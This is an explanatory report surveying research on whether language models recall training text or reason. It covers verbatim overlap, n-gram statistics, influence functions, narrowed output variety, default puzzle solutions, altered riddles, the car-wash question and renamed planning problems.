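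People copied less on similar tasks. The median human text contained no 50-character match, although plagiarism by some film reviewers raised the average overlap for reviews to over 7%. Some of the models' overlap consists of stock phrases. When the researchers asked for news articles, the overlap was almost twice as high for events in the models' training data as for later events. The models cannot have memorised reports of the later events, so standard news phrasing may account for roughly half of the overlap for the earlier ones.

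Aerni and colleagues searched a 10-terabyte copy of the web from 2022 because the companies had not published their training data, so they will have missed some matches. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) avoided this problem in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* by testing three models with public training data, including the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. They looked for matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters, in outputs of up to 256 tokens.

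| What the model received | Outputs containing a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A new sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

The highest figure comes from OLMo 3, which often wrote out coding exercises when it had no prompt. Most of the long matches without a prompt were boilerplate such as software licences, code and templates. Models seem to fall back on text they have seen many times when they have no prompt, but they seldom copy a long passage when given an ordinary sentence. Barmina and colleagues tested only models without post-training, so the rates for chat assistants may differ.

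Exact matching also misses copied text that the model has altered. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often fails to find the source of copied code when someone renames the variables, because each new name breaks up the match. Exact matching would miss a paraphrase for the same reason. Low rates of copying therefore rule out word-for-word recall as the usual source of a reply, but not the blended recall that Karpathy describes.

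### Predicting from counts of short sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. Before neural networks took over, language models commonly predicted the next word by counting n-grams. Suppose the entire training text consists of three sentences:

- the dog chased the ball
- the boy chased the cat
- the girl chased the cat

After "chased the", the word "cat" occurs twice and "ball" once, so a program that uses two words of context gives "cat" a probability of 2/3. A program that uses three words gives "ball" a probability of 1 after "dog chased the", because no other word follows that phrase. The phrase "fox chased the" never occurs, so the program drops "fox" and uses the counts for "chased the". This step, called back-off, handles empty rows in the lookup table by ignoring part of the prompt.

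Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, examined how well n-gram rules match a neural network's predictions. He trained a network with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories and a larger one on Wikipedia. Each of his 378 rules used up to seven tokens of context and either kept each token, dropped it or replaced it with a wildcard. For every prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's. That rule's top choice matched the network's for 78% to 79% of tokens in the stories and 68% in Wikipedia.

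These numbers are high partly because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the network's prediction. In the example above, one rule completes "the dog chased the" with "ball" and another with "cat", so some rule would match whichever word the network preferred. A single back-off rule, fixed in advance, matched only 56.7% of the network's top choices in the stories. Nguyen calls his result a description, not an explanation, because it doesn't predict which rule will fit next. Even the fixed rule's matches don't show that the network counts anything, because any two competent predictors will agree on easy words.

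Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, measured how well counting alone can predict human writing. Their program finds the longest stretch at the end of the prompt that also occurs in its data, then counts which tokens followed it there. Using 360 billion tokens of text, it predicted the next token correctly 47% of the time, compared with 29% for an ordinary 5-gram program, which looks only at the previous four tokens. Accuracy rose above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long. The program was good at finishing common phrases and names but poor at recalling facts.

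The 47% measures how repetitive human writing is, not what share of a neural network's output comes from lookup. Liu and colleagues also found that the program correctly predicted more than 20% of the words to which Llama 2 gave very low probabilities. A network that simply looked up the longest match should not miss so many of these words, although Llama 2's different training data may explain some of the misses.

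Counts of words and word sequences describe a language model best early in its training. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysed 1,418 saved versions of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tried to predict the probability a model gave to each word from how common the word is, its 5-gram probability and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding words. In the first phase of training, the models' predictions came to reflect mainly how common each word is. In the second, 5-gram probability became more important, and in the third, the pattern stabilised.

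At the peak, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' probabilities. The figure then fell, most in the largest models, but stayed above half. This is good evidence that familiarity still affects the models' predictions, since the fully trained models gave common words more probability than the 5-gram counts would justify. It is weaker evidence for recall, because the test sentences did not occur in the training data, and a model that understood English perfectly would also give higher probabilities to common words and to words that fit the topic.

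Larger models may depend less on short sequences. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) tested models on 3,085 short sentence openings that people had also completed. The correlation between a model's ranking of possible next words and the words' 5-gram scores fell from 0.57 in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model to 0.44 in the 2.8-billion-parameter one. The larger models were also closer to people's answers. After "He hated bees and feared encountering a", a 160-million-parameter model's top five continuations included "new", which is common after "a" but odd here. The 2.8-billion-parameter model's top five included "colony" and what looks like the start of "wasp".

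This seems to conflict with Michaelov and colleagues' finding that 5-gram probability had more weight in larger models, but the studies measured different things. Michaelov and colleagues separated the effect of 5-grams from that of word frequency and counted both in the models' own training data. Jacobs and Grobol calculated a single overall correlation and counted 5-grams in Wikipedia. Larger models may rely less on the frequency of single words and more on longer sequences, while also using information that neither kind of count contains.

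### Which documents influence an answer

A document can affect an answer without sharing any wording with it. To measure this directly, one would remove the document from the training data, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing so for millions of documents is impossible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

influence of document on answer ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

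Here g(document) is the small change to the model's parameters that would make the document more probable, and g(answer) is the change that would make the answer more probable. Training on the document raised the probability of the answer if the two changes point the same way, and lowered it if they point in opposite directions. The matrix H describes how sharply the overall training penalty rises as the parameters move in each direction, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the penalty rises slowly.

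In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. A typical factual question was which mountain is the tallest in the world. The reasoning questions involved simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line between two points.

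They then looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The larger model's factual figure is probably lower because it was asked more obscure questions, such as what year a particular library opened.

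The reasoning questions also had more influential documents in common than the factual questions, which mostly depended on separate sets of documents. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others, even though the numbers were different. Many of the most influential documents explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or in computer code. At least one such document was among the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from the training text and were not retrieving the answers.

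Confidence in this conclusion depends partly on how well influence functions work. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them on small models by removing selected sentences and retraining. The method did fairly well for some points of grammar, but poorly for facts such as the capital of Poland. At most 35% of the ten most influential sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, in this case Warsaw and Poland, and most mentioned only one.

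The facts were also hard to trace to particular sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact the model had learned, along with many that mentioned only one. The model trained on Wikipedia lost 261 of roughly 660 facts but still got the rest right. The search may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers correctly because the test was multiple-choice. But a model can apparently also learn a fact from indirect evidence, such as which cities the text often mentions in connection with Poland.

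This does not explain why Ruis and colleagues found such a large difference between factual and reasoning questions, since they used the same method for both. A more serious problem is that influence functions estimate the effect of removing one document at a time. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) points out that they may miss groups of texts that matter only together. Thousands of web pages contain 3 × 7 = 21, and removing any one of them would change almost nothing. A model that had memorised its times tables could therefore produce the same low influence scores on the arithmetic questions.

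The 5 million documents were also only a small sample of the training data. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have relied on rare documents outside the sample. They consider this unlikely because the sample contained intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, and those documents did not rank highly. However, their search found a complete answer to only one of the 20. They also left out post-training data and estimated influence on only some of the models' parameters.

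The slope questions are the strongest evidence for learned procedures, because the method identified documents that teach the right calculation for them. Ruis and colleagues also tried control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, and these mostly did not share influential documents. However, some of the overlap between reasoning questions came from the way solutions are laid out. A document can make a worked solution more probable by teaching the calculation or by showing what such a solution looks like, and an influence score does not separate the two effects.

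## When several answers are right, does a model give the most familiar one?

If a user asks for a metaphor about time, a language model will usually compare time to a river. Many other comparisons would be just as acceptable, so correctness doesn't explain the choice, but familiarity might. However, the "most familiar" answer could be the one that occurred most often in the training text, the one that begins with the most probable token, or the one with the highest probability as a whole reply, and these can be three different answers.

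### The likeliest token and the likeliest reply

Suppose a model can begin its reply with token A, which has a probability of 0.6, or token B, which has a probability of 0.4. After A, ten endings are equally likely, so each reply that begins with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.06. After B, one ending has a probability of 0.9, so that reply has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. A program that takes the most likely token at each step will choose A, even though the most likely complete reply begins with B and is six times as probable as any reply that begins with A.

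If the program samples from the probabilities instead, the model gives the B reply 36% of the time. This is its default answer, the one it gives most often, even though 60% of its replies begin with A. Lowering the temperature makes this default less common. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of replies that begin with A rises to 69%, and the B reply falls to 30% (assuming B has only one other ending).

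The default also depends on which replies count as the same answer. If the ten A replies are ten wordings of one joke, the model tells that joke 60% of the time, which makes it the default.

None of these probabilities is a count of the training text, and post-training can move them further from such counts.

### How preference training narrows replies

Chat models often give less varied replies than base models, which have only had pretraining. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this loss of variety to the people who compare replies during post-training. They argue that people prefer typical text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They measure how typical a reply is by the probability a base model gives it.

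One test for the bias used 6,874 pairs of replies from a collection of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt, and raters had judged them equally correct. The more typical reply still tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. Being one standard deviation more typical raised a reply's odds of getting the higher rating by 42% to 47%, depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. But typical text may also be clearer, and raters could reasonably reward that.

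*Verbalized Sampling* also derives what such a bias would do in training. Suppose the reward for a reply is its true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model. The model that best satisfies both has

p(reply) ∝ p_base(reply)^γ × exp(quality ÷ β), where γ = 1 + α ÷ β

If several replies are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Suppose the base model gives three equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If γ is 3, the trained model tells them with probabilities of 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. A modest preference for typical text can therefore make a slightly more probable reply the default. The study doesn't establish how large γ is in practice, because it estimated α from the average probability per token, whereas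 the formula uses the probability of the whole reply.

Human preferences don't cause all of the narrowing in models' answers. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the Olmo 3 models through post-training and found that the same training methods affected variety differently depending on the data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it is supposed to match.

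An answer can also become familiar through post-training alone. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Hamilton and Mimno on a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse. They traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, a source that a search of only the pretraining text would have missed.

If training makes less typical answers rarer without removing them, a different request should bring them back. In an example from *Verbalized Sampling*, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, about a coffee that got mugged. When asked once for five jokes and the probability of each, it told five different jokes. The table gives the average variety of replies across models, where 0% means all the replies have the same meaning.

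| Task | One reply per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for a list, and asking for probabilities added less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that asking for probabilities worked about as well as asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Either way, the model could still give the less common answers.

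### Do different models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions. The researchers turned each reply into a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 as the maximum. When one model answered a request 50 times, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Similarity between replies from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. The researchers also plotted 25 models' metaphors about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers.

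Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures lack a fair comparison. The original study compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is only about 0.1. Any two sensible replies to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs of replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

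They also had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. Of 750 replies from 15 models, 80.5% mentioned a river. Of 2,150 replies from the original study, 90.2% mentioned a river and 3.3% mentioned weaving. One metaphor dominated, and there were many rare ones. Metaphors for time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

The river metaphor fits the familiarity claim, since people have compared time to a river since antiquity, but neither study counted metaphors in the training text or established how often people would choose the river themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human writers but set the results aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data and text generated by other models as possible explanations but don't settle on a cause.

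### Puzzles with several solutions

Nobody can list every good metaphor about time, so it is hard to tell whether a model has lost the alternatives or merely prefers one. Hou and Tang (2026) avoided this problem in *Many Solutions, One Answer* by using puzzles whose solutions they could list in full. They tested six open-weight models from four developers.

In one set of 72 problems, the models had to match five items to five values using a list of forbidden pairings that left two, four or six solutions. For the other set, Hou and Tang took 48 public logic puzzles from a test called ZebraLogic and removed clues until two to four solutions remained. In one puzzle about three neighbours, for example, either Eric or Peter could be the one who loves soccer. Hou and Tang told the models in the prompts that any valid solution was acceptable, and each model answered each puzzle 32 times.

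Every model strongly favoured one solution. On matching problems with six solutions, even a model that chose evenly would give its most frequent solution about 26% of the time in a sample of this size. The models' actual rates were 28 to 47 percentage points higher. The models also tended to favour the same solutions. Across the 15 pairs of models, both models had the same most frequent solution on 63% to 91% of the matching problems and 66% to 95% of the logic puzzles. If one model in each pair had chosen evenly, the figures would have been about 30% and 39%.

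The models could still produce the other solutions. Hou and Tang tested this by adding facts that left only one solution. On the matching problems with six solutions, the three models they studied most closely gave the solution that came last in a fixed ranking only 4% to 10% of the time without the added facts, but at least 95% of the time with them. The added facts make the problem easier, so this shows only that the models can reach the solution, not that they considered it before.

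### What predicts the default

Each logic puzzle originally had a single solution, which remained valid after Hou and Tang removed clues. A model that remembered the published puzzle might favour that solution, but Hou and Tang found no sign of this. Among the four models they tested first, the original solution accounted for 32% to 37% of the cases in which two models agreed. It would have accounted for 42% if the models had chosen independently and evenly among the valid solutions. However, nobody knows whether the models saw these puzzles in training, and if they didn't, they had no original solution to remember.

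The order of a search was a much better predictor. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal each need a different meeting day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cal can't do Wednesday. A search in name order puts Ana on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, finds no day left for Cal, then goes back, moves Ben to Wednesday and puts Cal on Tuesday. A search that starts with the person who has the fewest options puts Cal on Monday, Ana on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. Both answers are valid, and each search stops at the first valid answer it finds.

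Hou and Tang noticed that the defaults on the matching problems resembled the results of a search that starts with the fewest options. They then generated 48 new problems, presented each in four ways, and recorded their predictions before running the models. Where the two search orders led to different solutions, the fewest-options rule matched more replies than name order did, by 26 to 45 percentage points depending on the model. Across all presentations, it correctly predicted the default 63% to 69% of the time, compared with 19% to 35% for name order and about 21% for a random guess. Hou and Tang added two of the six models only after developing the rule, and it worked for those models too.

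Hou and Tang replaced labels such as V1, V2 and V3 with arbitrary words to rule out a preference for familiar sequences. When they reversed the order of the words and exclusions in the prompt, the share of replies giving the solution predicted for the new order rose by 42 to 49 percentage points in the three models they tested. This is strong evidence that the order in the prompt affects which solution a model gives by default, since the puzzle and its solutions stayed the same.

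Shuffling the puzzle for each request spread the answers more widely. On problems with six solutions, the smallest model's answers were originally about as varied as if it had used 2.5 solutions equally often, and shuffling raised that number to about 4.6. Telling the models to choose a solution at random had almost no effect on the matching problems. That makes sense if a model reports the first solution it finds, because the instruction doesn't change the order of the puzzle.

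The rule has limits. Hou and Tang say it describes the models' outputs, not the computation that produces them. Even a mixture of eight search procedures accounted for only 52% to 80% of the pattern of answers on the matching problems, and the rest looked like random choice. The order that fits the models' answers also depends on the task. When the models had to schedule a meeting, five of the six favoured the earliest possible time. In a trip-planning task, starting with the city that had the fewest possible positions did not predict the default at all. The study did not test open-ended writing, so the rule may not apply to metaphors or jokes.

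Preference training does not seem to explain these defaults. Hou and Tang tested a smaller Olmo 3 model at three stages of post-training. After training on example replies but before preference training, the model's most frequent solution already made up 64% of its valid answers. The share was 70% after preference training, but the instructions supplied with the model had also changed. With the same instructions, the difference between the two stages was too small to distinguish from chance. Hou and Tang could not get enough valid answers from the base model to tell whether the default was already there after pretraining.

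The familiarity claim, as people usually state it, does not easily explain the results on the new matching problems. The training text probably doesn't contain these exact problems, so counting past answers would not have predicted the defaults. The models may still be using a familiar method, although applying one to a new puzzle is not recall. Programs that solve such puzzles have long started with the item that has the fewest options, and Hou and Tang suggest that shared problem-solving conventions may explain some of the agreement between models. To test whether a model also chooses the most familiar method, researchers would have to count how often each search order appears in the worked solutions it was trained on.

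## What happens when a question looks familiar but needs a different answer?

When several answers to a question are right, a model can favour one without being wrong. But if someone changes a well-known question so that the usual answer no longer fits, a model that still gives that answer makes a mistake. Researchers can check for this with a paired test, in which they give the model both versions of the question.

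Researchers can also do the reverse and keep the problem but change its wording. A model that works from the problem's structure should still find the same solution, while one that depends on recognising the wording should fail.

Neither kind of failure alone proves recall. People misread odd questions too, and unfamiliar wording can make a problem harder to follow even for a solver that doesn't rely on recall. The kind of mistakes the models make matters, as does whether people make the same ones.

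### Riddles without the trick

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) rewrote 30 riddles from the internet to remove the trick from each. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The answer is that Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so Friday can be a day of the week.

The researchers asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each. They also gave 100 adults six questions each on paper. The table shows the share of correct answers.

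| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models looked for a trick in 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles. People tended to make the opposite mistake, taking the original riddles too literally.

To measure how well each model remembered the original riddles, the researchers gave it the first 40% of each one and asked it to continue word for word. An increase of one standard deviation in recall was associated with 43% higher odds of answering the original correctly and 24% lower odds of answering the altered version correctly. This is good evidence for the recall claim, because a model that was just bad at riddles would do worse on both versions.

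A model that remembers a riddle doesn't always give the old answer when the riddle is altered. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet their scores on the altered versions differed by more than 50 percentage points. Changing a few words often changed how the models approached the question. On average, the models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to the originals and 49.7% of their answers to the altered versions.

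The models' mistakes could also come from reading the questions cooperatively. One altered riddle asks how someone who had 10 peaches and lost 3 can now have 7. People don't normally ask how something is possible unless it is surprising, so a helpful listener might look for a catch. The researchers partly allowed for this by accepting inventive answers that solved the problem. Human participants also read the same wording and mostly answered literally. However, few of them knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded the eight answers from those who did. The experiment therefore doesn't show how someone who knows the cowboy riddle by heart would respond to the altered version.

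Fascendini and colleagues accept that expecting a trick may be statistically rational if nearly every riddle-like question in the training text has one, but argue that models should still check whether this particular question does. In Bayesian terms, a trick has a high prior probability because it is familiar, but the word "Monday" should be enough evidence to outweigh that prior.

The researchers report that extended reasoning was off for all nine models. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation, which left the models little room to reason in writing. So the results are evidence about quick answers, and a model that failed here might notice the changed word if it could reason through the question before answering.

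### Should you walk to the car wash?

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread on social media. Someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, an article for the software company Opper, Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models chose driving every time and 33 never did. The usual reasoning in the wrong answers was that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel.

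The models' explanations rarely suggest that they assumed the car was already at the car wash, although a cooperative reader might, since asking whether to walk or drive implies that both would work. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that an automatic wash might require the car to be there, but still chose walking.

People make this mistake too. A survey company put the same question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Some of the others may have clicked without thinking, since the survey offered two buttons and no reason to be careful. Still, the result means that a wrong answer to this question is poor evidence that whoever gave it cannot reason.

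A right answer doesn't prove that a model reasoned correctly, either. In some runs, Sonar Pro, a model from the search company Perplexity, chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food to replace them causes pollution. Its reasoning left out the fact that the car had to be at the car wash.

### Removing the hidden requirement

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose asking a second question in which the hidden requirement no longer applies. For example, someone going to the same car wash to buy a gift card can walk. The answer should change if the model takes into account why the car is needed, but will stay the same if the model has only learned to recommend driving.

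The CORE-100 benchmark contains 100 pairs of questions that look similar but need different answers. In one pair, the first version mentions a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and the second replaces it with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the benchmark includes a pair only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each version and the two answers differed. This makes it less likely that a model fails because a question is ambiguous.

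The researchers use two probabilities to measure whether a model responds to the requirement:

S = pA − pR

Here pA is the probability that the model chooses the action the hidden requirement calls for (such as driving) when the requirement applies, and pR is the probability that it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the requirement. Selectivity, S, is pA minus pR. It is 1 for a model that always responds correctly and 0 for a model that ignores the requirement.

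| | pA | pR | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always recommends driving | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

An ordinary test of trick questions measures only pA, so Claude Opus 4.6 and a model that always recommended driving would both get a perfect score. Accuracy over both versions of each question is (pA + 1 − pR) ÷ 2, which is 0.91 for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 0.81 for GPT-5.4. All ten models scored lower on this combined measure than on the trick questions alone, because they applied an absent requirement more often than they missed a real one, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth.

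Pairs of questions also help when a trick question becomes famous. Once people have explained the car-wash question widely online, "drive" becomes a familiar answer that a newer model could recall. To get both questions in the pair right, the model would still have to answer "walk" when someone only wants a gift card from the car wash.

Selectivity ranged from 0.41 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.88 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The human raters scored 0.87, but that figure is optimistic because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the questions. These scores are evidence against the idea that models respond only to the familiar surface of a question, since such a model would score close to zero. They are less informative about recall, because nobody measured how familiar each situation was from the training text.

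The models had the most trouble with questions that, like the car-wash one, require an object to be at the destination. Across the ten models, pA was 0.73 for these questions and at least 0.92 for every other type. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

### How distance competes with the requirement

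Li and colleagues also measured how strongly seven open-weight models preferred walking at different distances. They compared the probabilities the model gave to the two answers:

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score means the model prefers walking. The researchers varied the distance to a car wash and to a coffee shop from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Driving to the car wash is right at any distance, but the best way to get to the coffee shop depends on how far away it is. If a model treated having the car there as a strict requirement, its score for the car wash would stay below zero and barely change with distance.

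In all seven models, the car wash score instead fell with distance in nearly the same way as the coffee shop score. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The hidden requirement shifted each model's whole curve towards driving by a roughly constant amount, which ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 across models, but did not flatten it.

Suppose a model's score for a coffee shop 50 metres away is 6, and the car wash lowers the score by 4. The result is 2, so the model still gives walking about seven times the probability of driving. If the coffee shop's score falls to 1 at two kilometres, the same reduction gives −3, and driving becomes about 20 times as probable as walking. The six models that failed the original question behaved much like this. They switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away.

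The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance, but its score also varied with distance. It gave the right answer because its preference for walking was weak. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score was only 0.9, so a shift of about 2.5 was enough to make it choose driving. In Wunderlich's test, the same model chose driving in only one of ten runs, so its success seems to depend on how the question is asked.

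Under Bayes' rule, each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the logarithm of the odds, which would appear as a constant shift. The models seem to treat the need for the car as something to weigh against the short distance, when it should settle the question. A single remembered answer would not change smoothly with distance, but a blend of many remembered discussions of walking and driving might. The experiment therefore counts against the simplest version of the recall claim, that models retrieve a single remembered answer, but not against Karpathy's "hazy recollection". The experiment required the models to answer immediately, without working through the problem first.

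### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

A model can also give a wrong answer after noticing what is wrong with the question. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that depend on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. They added numbers and other details to encourage the model to start calculating.

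The researchers tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, identifying the problem and declining the task in 54.8% of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 with 45.5%. The researchers revised and selected the requests to make a strong model fail, so these figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use.

GPT-5.5 recognised the problem but carried out the task anyway in 21.7% of its responses, and GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so in 44.0%. When the researchers took cases like these from four models and asked only about the underlying fact, more than 90% of the responses were correct. The models had the relevant knowledge in these cases and sometimes stated it, so their failure looks more like excessive compliance than an inability to see past a familiar pattern.

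Instructions can improve the answers, but it is harder to tell whether they improve the reasoning. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car-wash question 20 times under each of several conditions. The model never chose driving, the correct answer, when it received only the question. When it was told to describe the situation and the task before deciding, it chose driving 85% of the time. Stating the goal may have helped it take the car into account. But the study had no matching question for which walking was right, so the instruction may just have made the model more likely to choose driving in either case.

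Li and colleagues included questions in which the requirement was absent. They tried three instructions, including one to break the goal into steps, on four models. Selectivity clearly improved in only one of the 12 combinations, and by just 0.04. A fourth instruction was to imagine that the most important place or resource was unavailable. With it, DeepSeek R1 applied absent requirements 31 percentage points more often, while its accuracy on the trick questions barely changed. The instruction had made the model more cautious in general, a harm that a test with only trick questions would have missed.

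### The same plan in unfamiliar words

Kambhampati used the other kind of test, which keeps the problem and changes the wording. In a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, he described experiments with Blocks World, a standard planning problem that involves rearranging stacks of blocks one block at a time. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. When his group changed the names of the objects and actions, GPT-4's success rate collapsed, although conventional planning programs still solved the problems easily. He took this as evidence that GPT-4 had been retrieving approximate plans.

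*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) gives an example of the renamed rules, in which picking up a block becomes "attack". The solver can attack an object only if "province", "planet" and "harmony" are true. These mean, respectively, that the block has nothing on top of it, the block is on the table and the hand is empty. Afterwards "pain" is true, which means the hand is holding the block. The prompt contains all the rules, so solving the problem requires no outside knowledge.

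Reasoning models did much better than GPT-4. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary Blocks World problems, 52.8% of the renamed ones and 37.3% of those with random names. Earlier models had solved at most a few per cent of the renamed problems. The drop after renaming suggested that o1-preview relied on familiar words, though it could solve many problems without them.

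*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used much harder problems, some with hundreds of blocks. The researchers generated 360 new problems of eight types and checked every plan with a program. They then replaced all the names with random strings. They have since added newer models. The table gives the number of problems solved, with the best of three conventional planning programs for comparison.

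| | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1 fits Kambhampati's account well, but Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many problems as the best conventional planner. The problems were new and the names in them were meaningless, so the model could not have copied finished plans, some of which run to hundreds of steps, from its training text.

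The model's written reasoning showed that, even with random names, it consistently recognised four of the eight problem types, including Blocks World, from their structure alone. It never recognised the other four. After the renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, down from 104 in the types it recognised and 141 in the types it didn't. Recognition therefore does not seem to explain its success with random names, although the types also differ in difficulty.

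The model may still have recalled a method. In Blocks World, it often used the well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. But that strategy doesn't specify the moves for a new arrangement of blocks, so the model has to work them out from the prompt. By the narrow definition of retrieval, the model is deriving the plan with a familiar method.

It is also unclear how much of the remaining drop is due to lost recall. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) tested an older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, on 40 short Blocks World problems while replacing more and more of the ordinary names. Its success rate fell from 67.5% with the ordinary names to 47.5% with half of them replaced and 40.0% with all of them replaced. The extra mistakes were badly formed actions and actions that the rules didn't allow at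 that point. The model may have lost a familiar pattern, or it may have had more trouble keeping track of unrelated words, as people would if "harmony" stood for "the hand is empty". With only 40 problems, the exact size of the drop is also uncertain.

### Disguised probability paradoxes

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) disguised famous probability puzzles by putting the same logic in a different story. They tested eight models, each with and without extended reasoning. The models solved the original versions almost perfectly, apart from Simpson's paradox, in which a trend seen in separate groups can reverse in the combined data. On the disguised versions, performance fell by more than 20% on average. Since the models' original scores were so high, they probably still solved most of the disguised puzzles.

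The researchers see this as evidence that models rely on recognising familiar wording. They note that some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle anyway, so the drop could understate the effect. But a new story may just be harder to turn into mathematics, and the study did not test whether people had the same difficulty.

A variant of the famous Monty Hall problem provides a better test of recall because its right answer is the opposite of the original's. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a sheep (a goat in most tellings). The contestant should then switch to the remaining door, which hides the car two times out of three.

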